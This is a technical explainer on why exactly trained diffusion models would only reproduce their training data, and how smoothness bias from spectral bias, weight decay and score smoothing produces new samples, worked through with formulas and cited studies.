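# Smoothness Bias in Diffusion Models and Generalisation Beyond the Training Data

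## Why an exactly trained diffusion model would only copy its training data

A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning a program that learns from examples, such as photographs, and then produces new items of the same kind. Diffusion models are the leading method for generating images and video, and researchers also use them to design molecules. Training adds random noise to the examples and teaches a neural network to estimate the clean example from the noisy one. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a picture remains.

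For any finite training set, the exact noise-removing function has a known formula, and a generator that used it would output only its training examples. Trained networks mostly produce new images, so they must be learning the function with slight errors that happen to be useful. One explanation is that networks have a smoothness bias, meaning they learn a version of the exact function that changes more gradually from one input to the next.

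### Denoisers, scores and sampling

A training example y is a long list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every number gives x = y + σn, where n is standard Gaussian noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses noise levels from 0.002 to 80 on data with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise at 0.002 is too faint to notice, and at 80 nothing of the picture is visible.

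A denoiser D(x; σ) takes the noisy x and estimates the clean y. Training looks for the denoiser with the smallest average squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(y+\sigma n;\sigma)-y\|^2 .$$

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy x. The guess that minimises expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x, so a good denoiser returns a blurry image when the noise is heavy.

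The score is a different way of carrying the same information. Let p(x; σ) be the probability density of the noised data. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, an arrow attached to every point x that points towards more probable inputs. Tweedie's formula connects the arrow to the denoiser:

$$D(x;\sigma)=x+\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma).$$

The proof starts from the density of a Gaussian centred on y, whose gradient with respect to x is (y − x)/σ² times the density itself. Averaging this gradient over all the y that might lie behind x, and dividing by p, shows that the score equals (average y − x)/σ². Statisticians value the formula because it recovers the average clean value from the density of the noisy measurements alone. Geneticists use it to correct effect sizes that selection has inflated, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes.

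Generation then amounts to following the arrows while σ falls. The deterministic version obeys a differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=\frac{x-D(x;\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

*Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) describes the motion as moving toward the denoiser's output. A discrete step from noise level σ down to σ′ replaces x with (σ′/σ)·x + (1 − σ′/σ)·D(x; σ), so halving the noise level moves the point halfway to the denoiser's current estimate. The sampler then evaluates the denoiser again at the new position. The final step, to σ = 0, lands exactly on the denoiser's output.

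If the denoiser is exact and the steps are small, points that match the distribution of the noised data at one noise level will also match it at every lower level. Other samplers add fresh random noise along the way. Ranganath and Singhal (2026), in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, show why both kinds of sampler have the same distribution at each noise level even though individual points take different paths.

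Flow matching is a more recent version of the same idea. It draws a straight line from a noise sample x₀ to a training example x₁, so the point at time t, between 0 and 1, is (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which a sampler should move a point at position x and time t. The best velocity is again an average, here of x₁ − x₀ over all the lines that pass through x at time t. Dividing the point by t gives x₁ plus noise of level σ = (1 − t)/t, which is the noisy example a diffusion model trains on. The best velocity is (D − x)/(1 − t), where D is the average clean example given x. Flow matching also allows other paths, and Ranganath and Singhal point out that it matches the deterministic diffusion sampler only when both the path and the velocity match. For straight lines from Gaussian noise, results about denoisers also apply to velocity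 fields.

### The exact solution for a finite training set

Nobody has the true distribution of photographs. What a developer has is N training examples y₁, …, y_N, and training draws from those. Noising them gives a density made of N identical round humps, one on each example, which statisticians call a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p(x;\sigma)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal N(x;\,y_i,\sigma^2 I).$$

Karras and colleagues derive the best denoiser for this case in a few lines. The training loss is an integral over all noisy points x, and the value of D at one point does not constrain its value at another, so one can minimise the loss separately at each x. There it equals the sum over i of 𝒩(x; y_i, σ²I)·‖D − y_i‖², a quadratic function of D with a single lowest point. Setting its derivative to zero gives

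$$D(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

The weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances, so they are positive and sum to one. Training examples closer to x get larger weights, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Putting this D into Tweedie's formula gives the empirical score, which is the exact score of the noised training set. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) traces the formula to a 1961 statistics paper by Miyasawa.

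When σ is very large, differences in distance barely affect the weights, so the weights are nearly equal and D returns approximately the mean of the training set. Karras and colleagues evaluated the formula on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, and saw the output approach the dataset mean as the noise grew. When σ is very small, the nearest training example gets almost all the weight.

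### Two training points on a line

The smallest interesting case has two training examples, the numbers −1 and +1. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, builds most of his theory on it. The ratio of the weight on +1 to the weight on −1 is exp(2x/σ²), and so the weighted average becomes

$$D(x;\sigma)=\frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}}=\tanh(x/\sigma^2).$$

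Consider a noisy point slightly to the right of the middle, at x = 0.2 or even x = 0.05:

| Noise level σ | D at x = 0.05 | D at x = 0.2 | Slope of D at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |

At σ = 1 the denoiser returns about 0.20 for a point at 0.2, so the sampler barely moves it. At σ = 0.2 it returns 1.00 to two decimals, and the point heads for +1. When σ is above 1, the noised data have a single hump at zero, and the sampler draws points towards the middle. Below 1 the hump splits in two, and the sampler moves points away from the middle to one side or the other. The split gets sharper as σ falls, because the denoiser switches from −1 to +1 over a stretch whose width shrinks like σ². In a popular account of the same example, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*,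 Chen (2026) compares noisy points to gas particles in a force field. With the exact field, the room holding the particles divides almost perfectly into a left half and a right half, and every particle ends on one of the two training points.

### Copying is what the training loss asks for

In general, as σ approaches zero, the exact denoiser returns the nearest training example, and the sampler ends at the denoiser's estimate. Chen explains this as time reversal. Adding noise turns the training set into a cloud, and the exact empirical score reverses that process step by step, so sampling can only recover the training set at σ = 0. He also notes that the empirical score is the unique minimum of the training loss, so any function that generates something new must have a higher loss. Researchers call generating copies or near copies of training examples memorisation.

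With images, the copying starts early, while the sample is still mostly noise. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) drew 256 pairs of a noise sample and a training image. At points along the line between each pair, they compared the exact velocity with the direction to the paired image. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the two reached almost perfect agreement before t = 0.2, where the point is four parts noise to one part image (σ = 4). On a two-dimensional toy dataset, also with 50,000 points, they agreed only at intermediate to late times.

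The difference arises because the squared distances in the softmax add up over every coordinate. Suppose two images differ by about 0.7 in a typical pixel value. Over 3,072 values their squared distance is about 1,500, and at σ = 4 the image that was noised to produce x outweighs the other by a typical factor of e⁴⁷. With only two values per example the factor would be e^0.03, so the two would have nearly equal weight. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, draw the same conclusion from the wide spacing of training points in high dimensions.

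More data does little to prevent this copying. With unlimited examples, the empirical score would become the true score of the data, and exact training would then produce new samples. But Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, summarise earlier results, which found that the exact empirical score collapses onto the training set unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the examples vary.

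A diffusion model that generates new images therefore has a higher training loss than one that only copies its training data. Real models do sometimes copy, and Bertrand and colleagues cite several studies that recovered individual training photographs, logos and medical images from large diffusion models. Most outputs are new, though, so some error in the fit must be responsible. Arbitrary errors in the denoiser would leave static in the picture or produce shapes that resemble nothing in the data. We therefore need to explain which errors trained networks make and why those errors tend to produce sensible images.

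### Stopping the sampler early does not help

Stopping the sampler before σ reaches zero does not prevent copying, even though the nearest training example does not yet fully determine the score. Practitioners do stop it slightly early, because the score blows up as σ goes to zero. (This is different from stopping the network's training early.) *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) shows that, with the exact empirical score, the sampler's points at noise level σ follow the distribution of the noised training set at that level. Each output is therefore a training example plus Gaussian noise of size σ, up to a slight rescaling. This is a kernel density estimate, a classical method that estimates a distribution by placing a small blob of probability on every data point. Stopping earlier makes the blobs wider, which only adds more noise to the copies.

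They illustrated the result on CIFAR-10, where images generated with the empirical score looked just like training images with Gaussian noise added. In a second experiment, they used a two-dimensional Gaussian as the true distribution, so they also knew the true score. When they stopped sampling at a remaining noise level of about 0.14, the empirical score produced points clustered tightly around the training data, while the true score produced points spread out like fresh draws from the Gaussian.

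They also warn that theorists cannot tell from a low score error alone whether a model generalises or only repeats its training data. The average error of the empirical score, measured against the true score, shrank in proportion to 1/N as the training set grew. Standard theorems imply that a model with a small score error samples well, in the sense that the overall distribution of its outputs is close to the truth. But every output was still a blurred copy of a training example, which closeness between distributions does not detect.

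### Some geometry: eight points on a circle

A simple example has eight training points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The circle is the data manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved surface on or near which the data lie. Directions along the circle are tangential, and directions leading off it are normal. For photographs, the manifold would be the tiny part of pixel space that contains recognisable pictures, and it can't be drawn.

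The convex hull of the eight points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one, which here is the filled-in octagon. The barycentre of a group of points is their average. For two neighbouring points it is the midpoint of a side of the octagon, and for all eight it is the centre of the circle. The softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the exact denoiser's output always lies inside the octagon.

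The octagon and the circle meet only at the training points. The average of two neighbouring training points is new but lies slightly off the manifold, about 0.08 inside the circle. The arc between them is on the manifold but outside the octagon, which is the convex hull of the training data. On a straight manifold, such as the line through −1 and +1, the points between neighbours are both on the manifold and inside the convex hull.

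A function is smooth if its output changes gradually as its input moves. At low noise, the exact denoiser on the sheet of paper is far from smooth. It is nearly constant across a wedge around each training point, then jumps to the next point at the boundary between wedges. For functions of one variable, Chen measures the lack of smoothness by adding up all the changes in slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx, which is zero for a straight line. The slope of the two-point denoiser tanh(x/σ²) climbs from 0 to 1/σ² and falls back again, so the total is 2/σ², which is 2 at σ = 1 and 50 at σ = 0.2.

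### Spectral bias

The main reason to expect networks to smooth over such jumps is that neural networks in general tend to learn slow variation before fast variation. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fast waves were up to ten times taller, so height did not explain the order. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias.

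In another experiment they added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The network matched the true labels after about 200 training steps and only later began to reproduce the noise. Sharp jumps contain a lot of high frequency, so a network with this bias should be slow to learn the exact denoiser's ridges. Scarvelis and colleagues give spectral bias as their reason for smoothing the score by hand.

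Rahaman and colleagues also found, however, that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a manifold of complicated shape, and image data may well lie on one. "Frequency" also means something slightly different in work on diffusion training, where theorists usually divide what a network learns into modes and study how fast it learns each one. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) note in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that, for faces, the leading modes are coarse variations in shape and the trailing ones are fine texture.

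Spectral bias affects the order in which a network learns modes, so training eventually reaches the slow ones too. Urfin and colleagues worked this out for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, a standard simplification. They found two groups of modes. The time needed to learn the modes that describe the data as a whole does not grow with the number of training examples, N. The modes tied to the noise around individual examples, which drive the copying, take longer by a factor of roughly N/d, where d is the number of values in each example. They found the same split in realistic image networks trained on photographs of celebrities. On this account, a network stopped between these two times has learned the overall pattern of the data without the ridges that separate one example from the next, but a network trained for long enough ends up copying.

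## Theory: the score a regularised network learns, and where it sends samples

Weight decay has a more lasting effect than early stopping, which keeps a network smooth only by cutting training short. This common training setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Chen worked out which function weight decay favours when a small network learns from the two training points −1 and +1, then solved the sampling equation to find where that function sends each noisy point. Some points end up between −1 and +1, though his theorem covers only cases where few do.

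### What weight decay penalises

Chen's network has one hidden layer of ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit computes v·max(0, wx + b), where x is the input and w, b and v are learned. Its output is zero on one side of a corner and a sloped line on the other. The network adds up the units' outputs, so its graph consists of straight segments joined at the units' corners.

The weight decay penalty for each unit is ½(w² + v²), which leaves out b. Doubling w and b while halving v changes the penalty but not the function. The penalty is smallest when |w| = |v|, where it equals |wv|, which is also the size of the change in slope at the unit's corner. The smallest penalty for the whole network is therefore the sum of the sizes of these changes, ∫|f″(x)|dx, the measure of unsmoothness from the two-point example.

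Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved an exact version. With unlimited hidden units, the smallest possible weight cost of a function f of one variable is

$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The second quantity accounts for a function's overall slope. The line f(x) = x has no curvature, but representing it takes two ReLU units, one active on each side of a corner, and their weights add 2 to the penalty. Chen assumes an extra linear connection from input to output that is exempt from weight decay, so the penalty depends only on curvature.

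Several functions can share the lowest cost. Savarese and colleagues showed that joining the data points with straight lines always gives a minimum-cost fit. But when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, they got two different curves, both with the minimum cost of 4.35. Replacing a sharp corner with a gradual bend doesn't change the cost, as long as the slope keeps changing in the same direction. So a theorem about cost narrows down what a network learns but doesn't fully determine it.

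*Analyzing Neural Network-Based Generative Diffusion Models through Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Pilanci, 2024) studies the related problem of fitting a score to one-dimensional training points without added noise. It rewrites training as a convex problem and finds a piecewise-linear solution with corners only at training points.

### A ramp in place of a step

At low noise the exact denoiser tanh(x/σ²) is almost a step, which jumps from −1 to +1 at the midpoint. Chen compares it with a ramp:

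$$D(x)=\begin{cases}-1 & x\le -(1-\delta)\\[2pt] x/(1-\delta) & |x|<1-\delta\\[2pt] +1 & x\ge 1-\delta\end{cases}$$

He writes this as a formula for the score, and Tweedie's formula converts one into the other. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the distance from each training point to the nearest corner of the ramp. Averaging the step over all points within a distance h = 1 − δ gives exactly this ramp, so the ramp is an example of score smoothing with width h.

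At low noise, nearly all noisy points lie close to −1 or +1, so a denoiser with a low loss must be nearly flat around both. Between them it has to climb by 2 over a gap 2 wide, so its slope must reach at least 1 somewhere. Going from flat to a slope of 1 and back changes the slope by a total of 2. The ramp is close to this minimum, with a total of 2/(1 − δ), or 2.5 for δ = 0.2, while the exact denoiser at σ = 0.2 has a total of 50.

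A smaller δ makes the ramp cheaper still but raises the loss. Chen defines the loss as σ² times the average squared difference between the learned score and the empirical score. On this scale, a network whose score was zero everywhere, and which therefore left all noisy points where they were, would have a loss of about 1 at low noise. The ramp goes wrong only for points that the noise has pushed more than δ towards the middle. If δ = κσ for some constant κ, the share of such points is the same at every low noise level. As σ shrinks, the loss then approaches ½F(κ), where

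$$F(\kappa)=2\int_\kappa^\infty (u-\kappa)^2\,\varphi(u)\,du$$

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. F falls from 1 at κ = 0 towards zero.

Chen's theorem applies to any loss tolerance ε below 0.015 and any κ with F(κ) ≤ ε. When the noise level is low enough, the ramp with δ = κσ has a loss below ε, and its total curvature is less than 1 + 8√ε times the smallest possible for a function with a loss below ε.

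That factor is 1.25 for ε = 0.001 and 1.98 for ε = 0.015, so when ε is near its upper limit, the ramp may have nearly twice the minimum curvature. The factor exceeds 1 because other functions that are allowed some loss can tilt slightly around the training points instead of lying flat, which reduces their changes of slope. Chen's proof allows for the largest such reduction.

### Solving the sampling equation

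The sampler follows dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ. On the ramp D = x/(1 − κσ), and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=-\frac{\kappa x}{1-\kappa\sigma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x(\sigma)=c\,(1-\kappa\sigma)$$

for some constant c. Suppose that smoothing starts at noise level σ₀, with κσ₀ below 1, and that a point is then at x₀. If |x₀| is less than 1 − κσ₀, the point ends at x₀/(1 − κσ₀).

With κ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.2, the ramp initially runs from −0.8 to 0.8. A point at 0.4 ends at 0.5, whereas the exact denoiser would send it to 1. The ramp's estimate for this point stays at 0.5 throughout, so the point moves there in a straight line. A point at 0.85 starts beyond the ramp, where D = 1. Its distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to σ, and it ends on the training example. The edge of the ramp, at 1 − κσ, moves outwards as fast as the points on it, so no point crosses from one region to the other. In his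 popular account, Chen calls the middle region an "interpolation zone".

The outputs then consist of two spikes, one on each training point, and a continuous spread over the whole interval between them. Chen also bounds the mismatch between the output and an even spread over the interval, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is finite, while the divergence for the exact denoiser is infinite. But the bound is loose. With κ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.2 it is about 10.6, which would still allow the spread to be tens of thousands of times thinner than an even one.

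The interpolation depends on δ shrinking in proportion to σ, which a low curvature cost does not guarantee. For ε = 0.001 and low noise, a ramp with δ fixed at 0.08 also has a loss below ε and a total curvature within 1 + 8√ε of the minimum. But its slope stays at about 1.09, so a point's distance from the midpoint grows in proportion to σ^(−0.087) as σ falls. Every point except the midpoint eventually leaves the ramp and ends on a training example.

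Between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.002, the drift increases a point's distance from the middle by a factor of only 1.5, so a real sampler would finish with many points still in between. The argument for tying δ to σ is that a smaller δ lowers the curvature, and a fixed loss tolerance lets δ shrink along with the noise. A network close enough to the true minimum would have a ramp with δ tied to σ, but the theorem's factor is too loose to rule out other solutions.

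### How many samples land between the training points

Chen's formulas define the share of samples that land in between, but he does not put a number on it. The calculation is short. At noise level σ₀, a noisy point that started from +1 is at 1 + σ₀n, where n is standard normal. It lies on the ramp if the noise has pushed it more than κσ₀ towards −1, but not so far that it reaches the flat part around −1. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the probability is

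$$\Phi(-\kappa)-\Phi(\kappa-2/\sigma_0)\;\le\;\Phi(-\kappa).$$

Points that started from −1 have the same probability by symmetry. At low noise the subtracted term is negligible, so the share hardly depends on where smoothing starts.

| κ | Loss at low noise, ½F(κ) | Largest share of samples between the points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 15.9% |
| 1.2 | 0.048 | 11.5% |
| 1.66 | 0.015 | 4.8% |
| 1.91 | 0.0075 | 2.8% |
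| 2 | 0.0058 | 2.3% |
| 2.75 | 0.0005 | 0.3% |

The theorem requires F(κ) ≤ ε < 0.015, so κ must be above about 1.91 and the share is below 3%. This is stricter than necessary for two points, because their loss is only half of F. The tolerance alone would allow κ as low as about 1.66, with a share just under 5%. With a long row of evenly spaced training points, samples can fall into a gap on either side, so the share nearly doubles, to 5.6% at κ = 1.91.

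Many of the new samples are also close to copies of training points. With κ = 1.91 and σ₀ = 0.2, a sample that lands between −1 and +1 is on average about 0.12 from the nearest training point.

So in the cases the theorem covers, weight decay makes the model produce some new samples, but at least 94 in 100 are still copies. This falls far short of explaining why most outputs of real models are new. For half of the samples from a long row of points to land in the gaps, κ would have to be about 0.67. The loss would then be about 0.30, which is 20 times the maximum the theorem allows.

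The ceiling of 0.015 comes from the inequalities in the proof, and ramps don't suddenly incur a large penalty above it. Chen's simulation uses κ = 1.2, and the ramps he matched to trained networks at σ ≈ 0.22 have κ from about 1.5 to 2.9. The theorem is best read as a proof that the mechanism exists. A network whose output is mostly new has to depart much further from the exact score at low noise than the theorem allows.

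### A line inside a larger space

In a space of many dimensions, the two training points lie on a line, and noise moves points both along it (the tangential direction) and off it (the normal directions). For each normal coordinate x_i, the empirical score is −x_i/σ², which is linear in x_i. Averaging a linear function over a symmetric window returns the same function, and a network with an unpenalised linear connection can represent it without any regularisation penalty. Smoothing therefore does not change the normal part of the score, and a point's distance from the line shrinks in proportion to σ, as it does under the exact score. Only the tangential pull towards the training points weakens, so samples end exactly on the line, some of them between the two training points.

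Other ways of limiting the score lack this selectivity. Chen points to methods that cap the score or shrink it as a whole, but these also weaken the pull towards the line, so samples remain scattered in all directions around it.

Chen proves near-optimality here with the same ε, κ and factor. His penalty measures the function's curvature along every straight line through the space and takes the largest value. Weight decay penalises a slightly different quantity. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with several inputs, the weight penalty depends on the Radon transform of a power of the function's Laplacian, the sum of its second derivatives. The Radon transform collects averages over all flat slices of the space.

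This mismatch does not matter when the training points lie on a line. Restricting a ReLU network to a straight line cannot raise its weight penalty, so the full network's penalty is at least the amount required by its curvature along that line. A network whose units all point along the data line can reproduce the ramp with the same penalty as in one dimension. The ramp is therefore near-optimal under the true weight penalty too. This argument requires all the data to lie on a single line. For curved manifolds, Chen provides experiments in which trained networks also interpolate.

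Real data vary in many tangential directions, which could raise the share of new samples. Suppose the training points form a large regular grid in twelve directions and the network learns a ramp with κ = 1.91 along each one. A sample then matches a training example only if it matches in all twelve directions, which happens about half the time. The ramps cause a loss of about 0.015 per direction, or 0.18 in total, and Chen's theorem limits the total. Most of the new samples would differ from a training example in only one or two directions.

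### A close fit and good samples exclude each other

The link between fitting the training data closely and copying it is general. In ordinary prediction tasks, large networks often fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Test error can even follow a "double descent", falling, rising and then falling again as the network grows. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that, in most practical settings, diffusion models cannot overfit benignly.

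Their basic argument applies to any network. At a given noise level σ, the training error is the network's average squared distance from the empirical score, and the test error is its average squared distance from the true score. A network can be close to both scores only if the scores are close to each other, and the expected sum of the two errors is at least half the average squared distance between the scores. If the data have a reasonably smooth density, this distance grows without limit as σ falls to zero.

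A more detailed version gives the number of examples N that a model would need for both errors to be small:

$$N\ge(8\sigma\sqrt d)^{-d'/2}.$$

Here d is the number of values in each example, d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and σ is a low noise level set by the size of the training error. The required number of examples grows exponentially with d′ once 8σ√d is below 1. The constants are loose, though. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the formula requires more than one example only when σ is below about 0.0023, which is near the lowest noise level practitioners use. The formula alone therefore proves little at realistic settings.

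Farghly and colleagues trained image networks of increasing width on a subset of CIFAR-10 until training converged. The narrowest networks made poor images, wider ones made good new images, and the widest reproduced the training set. As width increased, test error fell and then rose, with no second descent.

They use a linear model to explain the contrast with ordinary prediction. When a regression problem has more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and training tends to pick the one with the smallest weights, which is often a good choice. In a diffusion model, the added noise spreads each training example over all directions of the space, so the loss determines the function everywhere. Only one function fits perfectly, so a preference for small weights can't affect which one is chosen.

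By the same reasoning, Chen's assumptions exclude a network that has learned the true score. When the noise is much smaller than the spacing between training examples, the true distribution looks locally flat along the manifold, so the best estimate of the clean point's position along it is the noisy point's position. On Chen's scale, a network that had learned the true score would have a loss of about 1 for every tangential direction, far above the ceiling of 0.015.

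### Smoothness across noise levels

Chen's theorem assumes that a separate network learns the score at each noise level. In practice a single network handles all of them, with σ as an extra input, so what it learns at one noise level affects its output at the next. Farghly and colleagues studied the extreme case of a linear network that has to use the same score at every noise level. At low noise its solution is that of ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on squared weights. The average noise over the training range sets the strength of the penalty. As σ falls, the test error of separate networks grows without bound, while that of the shared network stays bounded, though its training error is higher.

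A linear score can only generate samples from a Gaussian distribution, so it cannot copy single examples. It overfits by confining samples to the directions in which the training examples happen to vary. The team therefore tested a standard image network that was not given the noise level. They trained it on ranges of noise levels that all started at the same low level, and measured its errors at that level. Widening the range always raised the training error, but the test error first fell and then rose, so sharing one network across noise levels helps up to a point.

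Smoothness across noise levels and smoothness in the noisy input favour similar functions here. As σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the slope of the exact denoiser at the midpoint rises from 25 to 100, while the slope of the ramp with κ = 1 falls from 1.25 to 1.11. A network that changes only gradually with σ could match the ramp easily but would have difficulty matching the exact denoiser.

Early stopping also keeps the test error bounded in the linear model, provided training ends after a time of order 1/σ². In the image experiments, wider networks did not perform worse when training stopped at the best time. This agrees with the two training times that Urfin and colleagues derived.

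### Penalising the velocity field directly

If regularity prevents copying, a developer could also impose it directly, without a network. *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (Ruthotto and Treister, 2026) does this by finding the velocity field that minimises the usual training loss plus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the integral, over the whole space, of the squared derivatives of order k, where the weight λ may vary during sampling. With k = 0 it measures the size of the velocity, with k = 1 its first derivatives, and with k = 2 its second derivatives.

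When the penalty is on the size of the velocity, the best field at each point is the exact, copying velocity times ρ/(ρ + λ). Here ρ is the density of the noised training data at that point and λ is the strength of the penalty. Near the end of sampling, the density around the training points grows like σ^(−D), where σ is the noise level and D is the number of dimensions. For any fixed λ, the factor then approaches 1 and the copying velocity returns. To prevent this, λ has to grow at least as fast as σ^(−D). The velocity then stays bounded, but a large λ makes it so small that samples hardly move from the random noise where they started.

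Derivative penalties link each point to its neighbours, which a penalty on size does not, but they work only if the order k of the derivative is high enough for the dimension D. To copy the training data, a field needs a sharp feature of width w around each training point. For a bump of height 1 and width w, the integral of the squared k-th derivatives is proportional to w^(D−2k). If 2k is smaller than D, this penalty vanishes as the bump narrows, so the field can follow every training point with almost no penalty. If 2k is larger than D, the penalty grows without limit.

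For a λ that stays bounded and never falls to zero, and for training points in general position (meaning no special alignment), the results are as follows:

| Penalty on the velocity field | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (k = 0) | copies | copies | copies | copies | copies |
| First derivatives (k = 1) | stable | borderline | copies | copies | copies |
| Second derivatives (k = 2) | stable | stable | stable | open | copies |

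"Copies" means that the field approaches the copying velocity. Ruthotto and Treister do not prove that every sampler following such a field reproduces the training set. "Stable" means that a small shift in the training points changes the field only slightly throughout sampling. The exact velocity is far from stable near the end of sampling, where moving a training point a small distance changes the nearby field by roughly that distance divided by σ.

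In the stable cases with k = 2, the denoiser corresponding to the field returns its input unchanged as the noise vanishes, as it does for the true distribution. The loss relative to the exact velocity is then at least 1 per dimension on Chen's scale. So a second-derivative penalty whose weight does not fade loses the close fit at low noise, while Chen's fixed tolerance preserves it. Most of the difference in copying between the two analyses comes from this choice between penalty and tolerance.

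Their experiments used six known distributions in one and two dimensions, with 100 to 3,000 training points. They represented the fields with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and solved for the best field directly, so neither a network nor its training could add hidden smoothing. They measured the total variation distance between the generated and the true distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for pure copying.

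Making the spline grid finer changed the error by at most 0.007 with the second-derivative penalty, but raised it towards 1 with the size penalty. On a one-dimensional target with three peaks, 31% of samples fell within 0.001 of a training point with the size penalty, compared with 15 to 17% with the derivative penalties.

With 3,000 points, the errors under the second-derivative penalty ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. Overall, the penalty did about as well as well-tuned kernel density estimates. It did better on the two targets whose mass lies near a curve, where its error was 23 to 39% lower, except on one of them when it had only 100 points. On the one-dimensional targets, the penalty also did better than averaging the velocity over a neighbourhood.

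The table looks discouraging for images, because in 3,072 dimensions a penalty of this type would need derivatives of order 1,537 or more unless its weight grew during sampling. Ruthotto and Treister note that a second-derivative regulariser like the one in score smoothing is of too low an order in five or more dimensions.

But their penalty adds up squared derivatives over the whole volume, and a narrow bump occupies almost none of it. Chen's penalty measures total curvature along the straight line where it is largest. Along a line through a bump of width w, the total curvature is about 1/w in any number of dimensions. The weight decay penalty on a two-layer ReLU network is at least that large, by the same argument about restricting a network to a line. Narrow bumps therefore have a large penalty in these networks, even though their volume penalty can be small.

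*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this by comparing the steepest slopes of the empirical and true scores. If the training points are well separated, the steepest slope of the empirical score grows at least like 1/σ⁴ times the smallest squared distance between two training points, while that of the true score stays much smaller at low noise. Weight decay keeps the weight matrices small, which limits how steep the network can be. A network with strong weight decay can therefore hardly represent the empirical score at low noise, so the paper proposes weight decay as a way to reduce copying.

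All of these results cover only networks with one hidden layer or fields without any network. *Optimal score function estimation via derivatives constraints* (2026) derives how quickly estimators with bounded derivatives approach the true score as data accumulate. It adds that a second-derivative penalty in deeper networks could explain why models with so many parameters estimate scores properly, but nobody has yet proved that deeper networks have such a penalty.

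## Theory: smoothed scores point to averages of training examples

The theorems about weight decay cover small networks and very simple data. A more general approach is to smooth the exact score directly, without a network, and work out where the samples end up. Scarvelis and colleagues did this for an arbitrary training set and proved that each sample ends at the average of a small group of training examples. These averages can be new points, so smoothing can stop the sampler from merely copying the training set. But averages of photographs are blurred, and in high dimensions new data points are almost never averages of training examples. A regularised network can also produce points that are not such averages.

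### Why samples end in the convex hull

The exact denoiser averages the training examples, so its output lies in their convex hull at every noise level, as Permenter and Yuan note in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023).

The samples also end in the hull. A step from noise level σ to σ′ replaces x with (σ′/σ)x + (1 − σ′/σ)D. Let q be the point of the hull nearest to x. The same mixture of q and D also lies in the hull, and its distance from the new position is σ′/σ times the distance from x to q. So the distance to the hull shrinks at least in proportion to σ and reaches zero when σ does. The argument requires only that D lie in the hull, so it holds for any denoiser that returns weighted averages of training examples, smoothed or not.

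*Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of sampling. A sample moves towards the mean of the data, then towards a local cluster, and finally towards a single training example. The choice of weighted average hardly matters at the start. Permenter and Yuan report that practical models usually start at a distance of 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set, so any two points in the convex hull of the training set are separated by at most 1 or 2% of the distance still to travel.

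With the exact denoiser, samples reach almost none of the hull. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) divides the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one training example. The paper proves that a sample can end only on a training example or on a boundary between cells, and its numerical tests indicate that random starting points end on a boundary with probability zero. For example, with three training examples the hull is a triangle, and samples reach only its corners.

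### Averaging over perturbed copies

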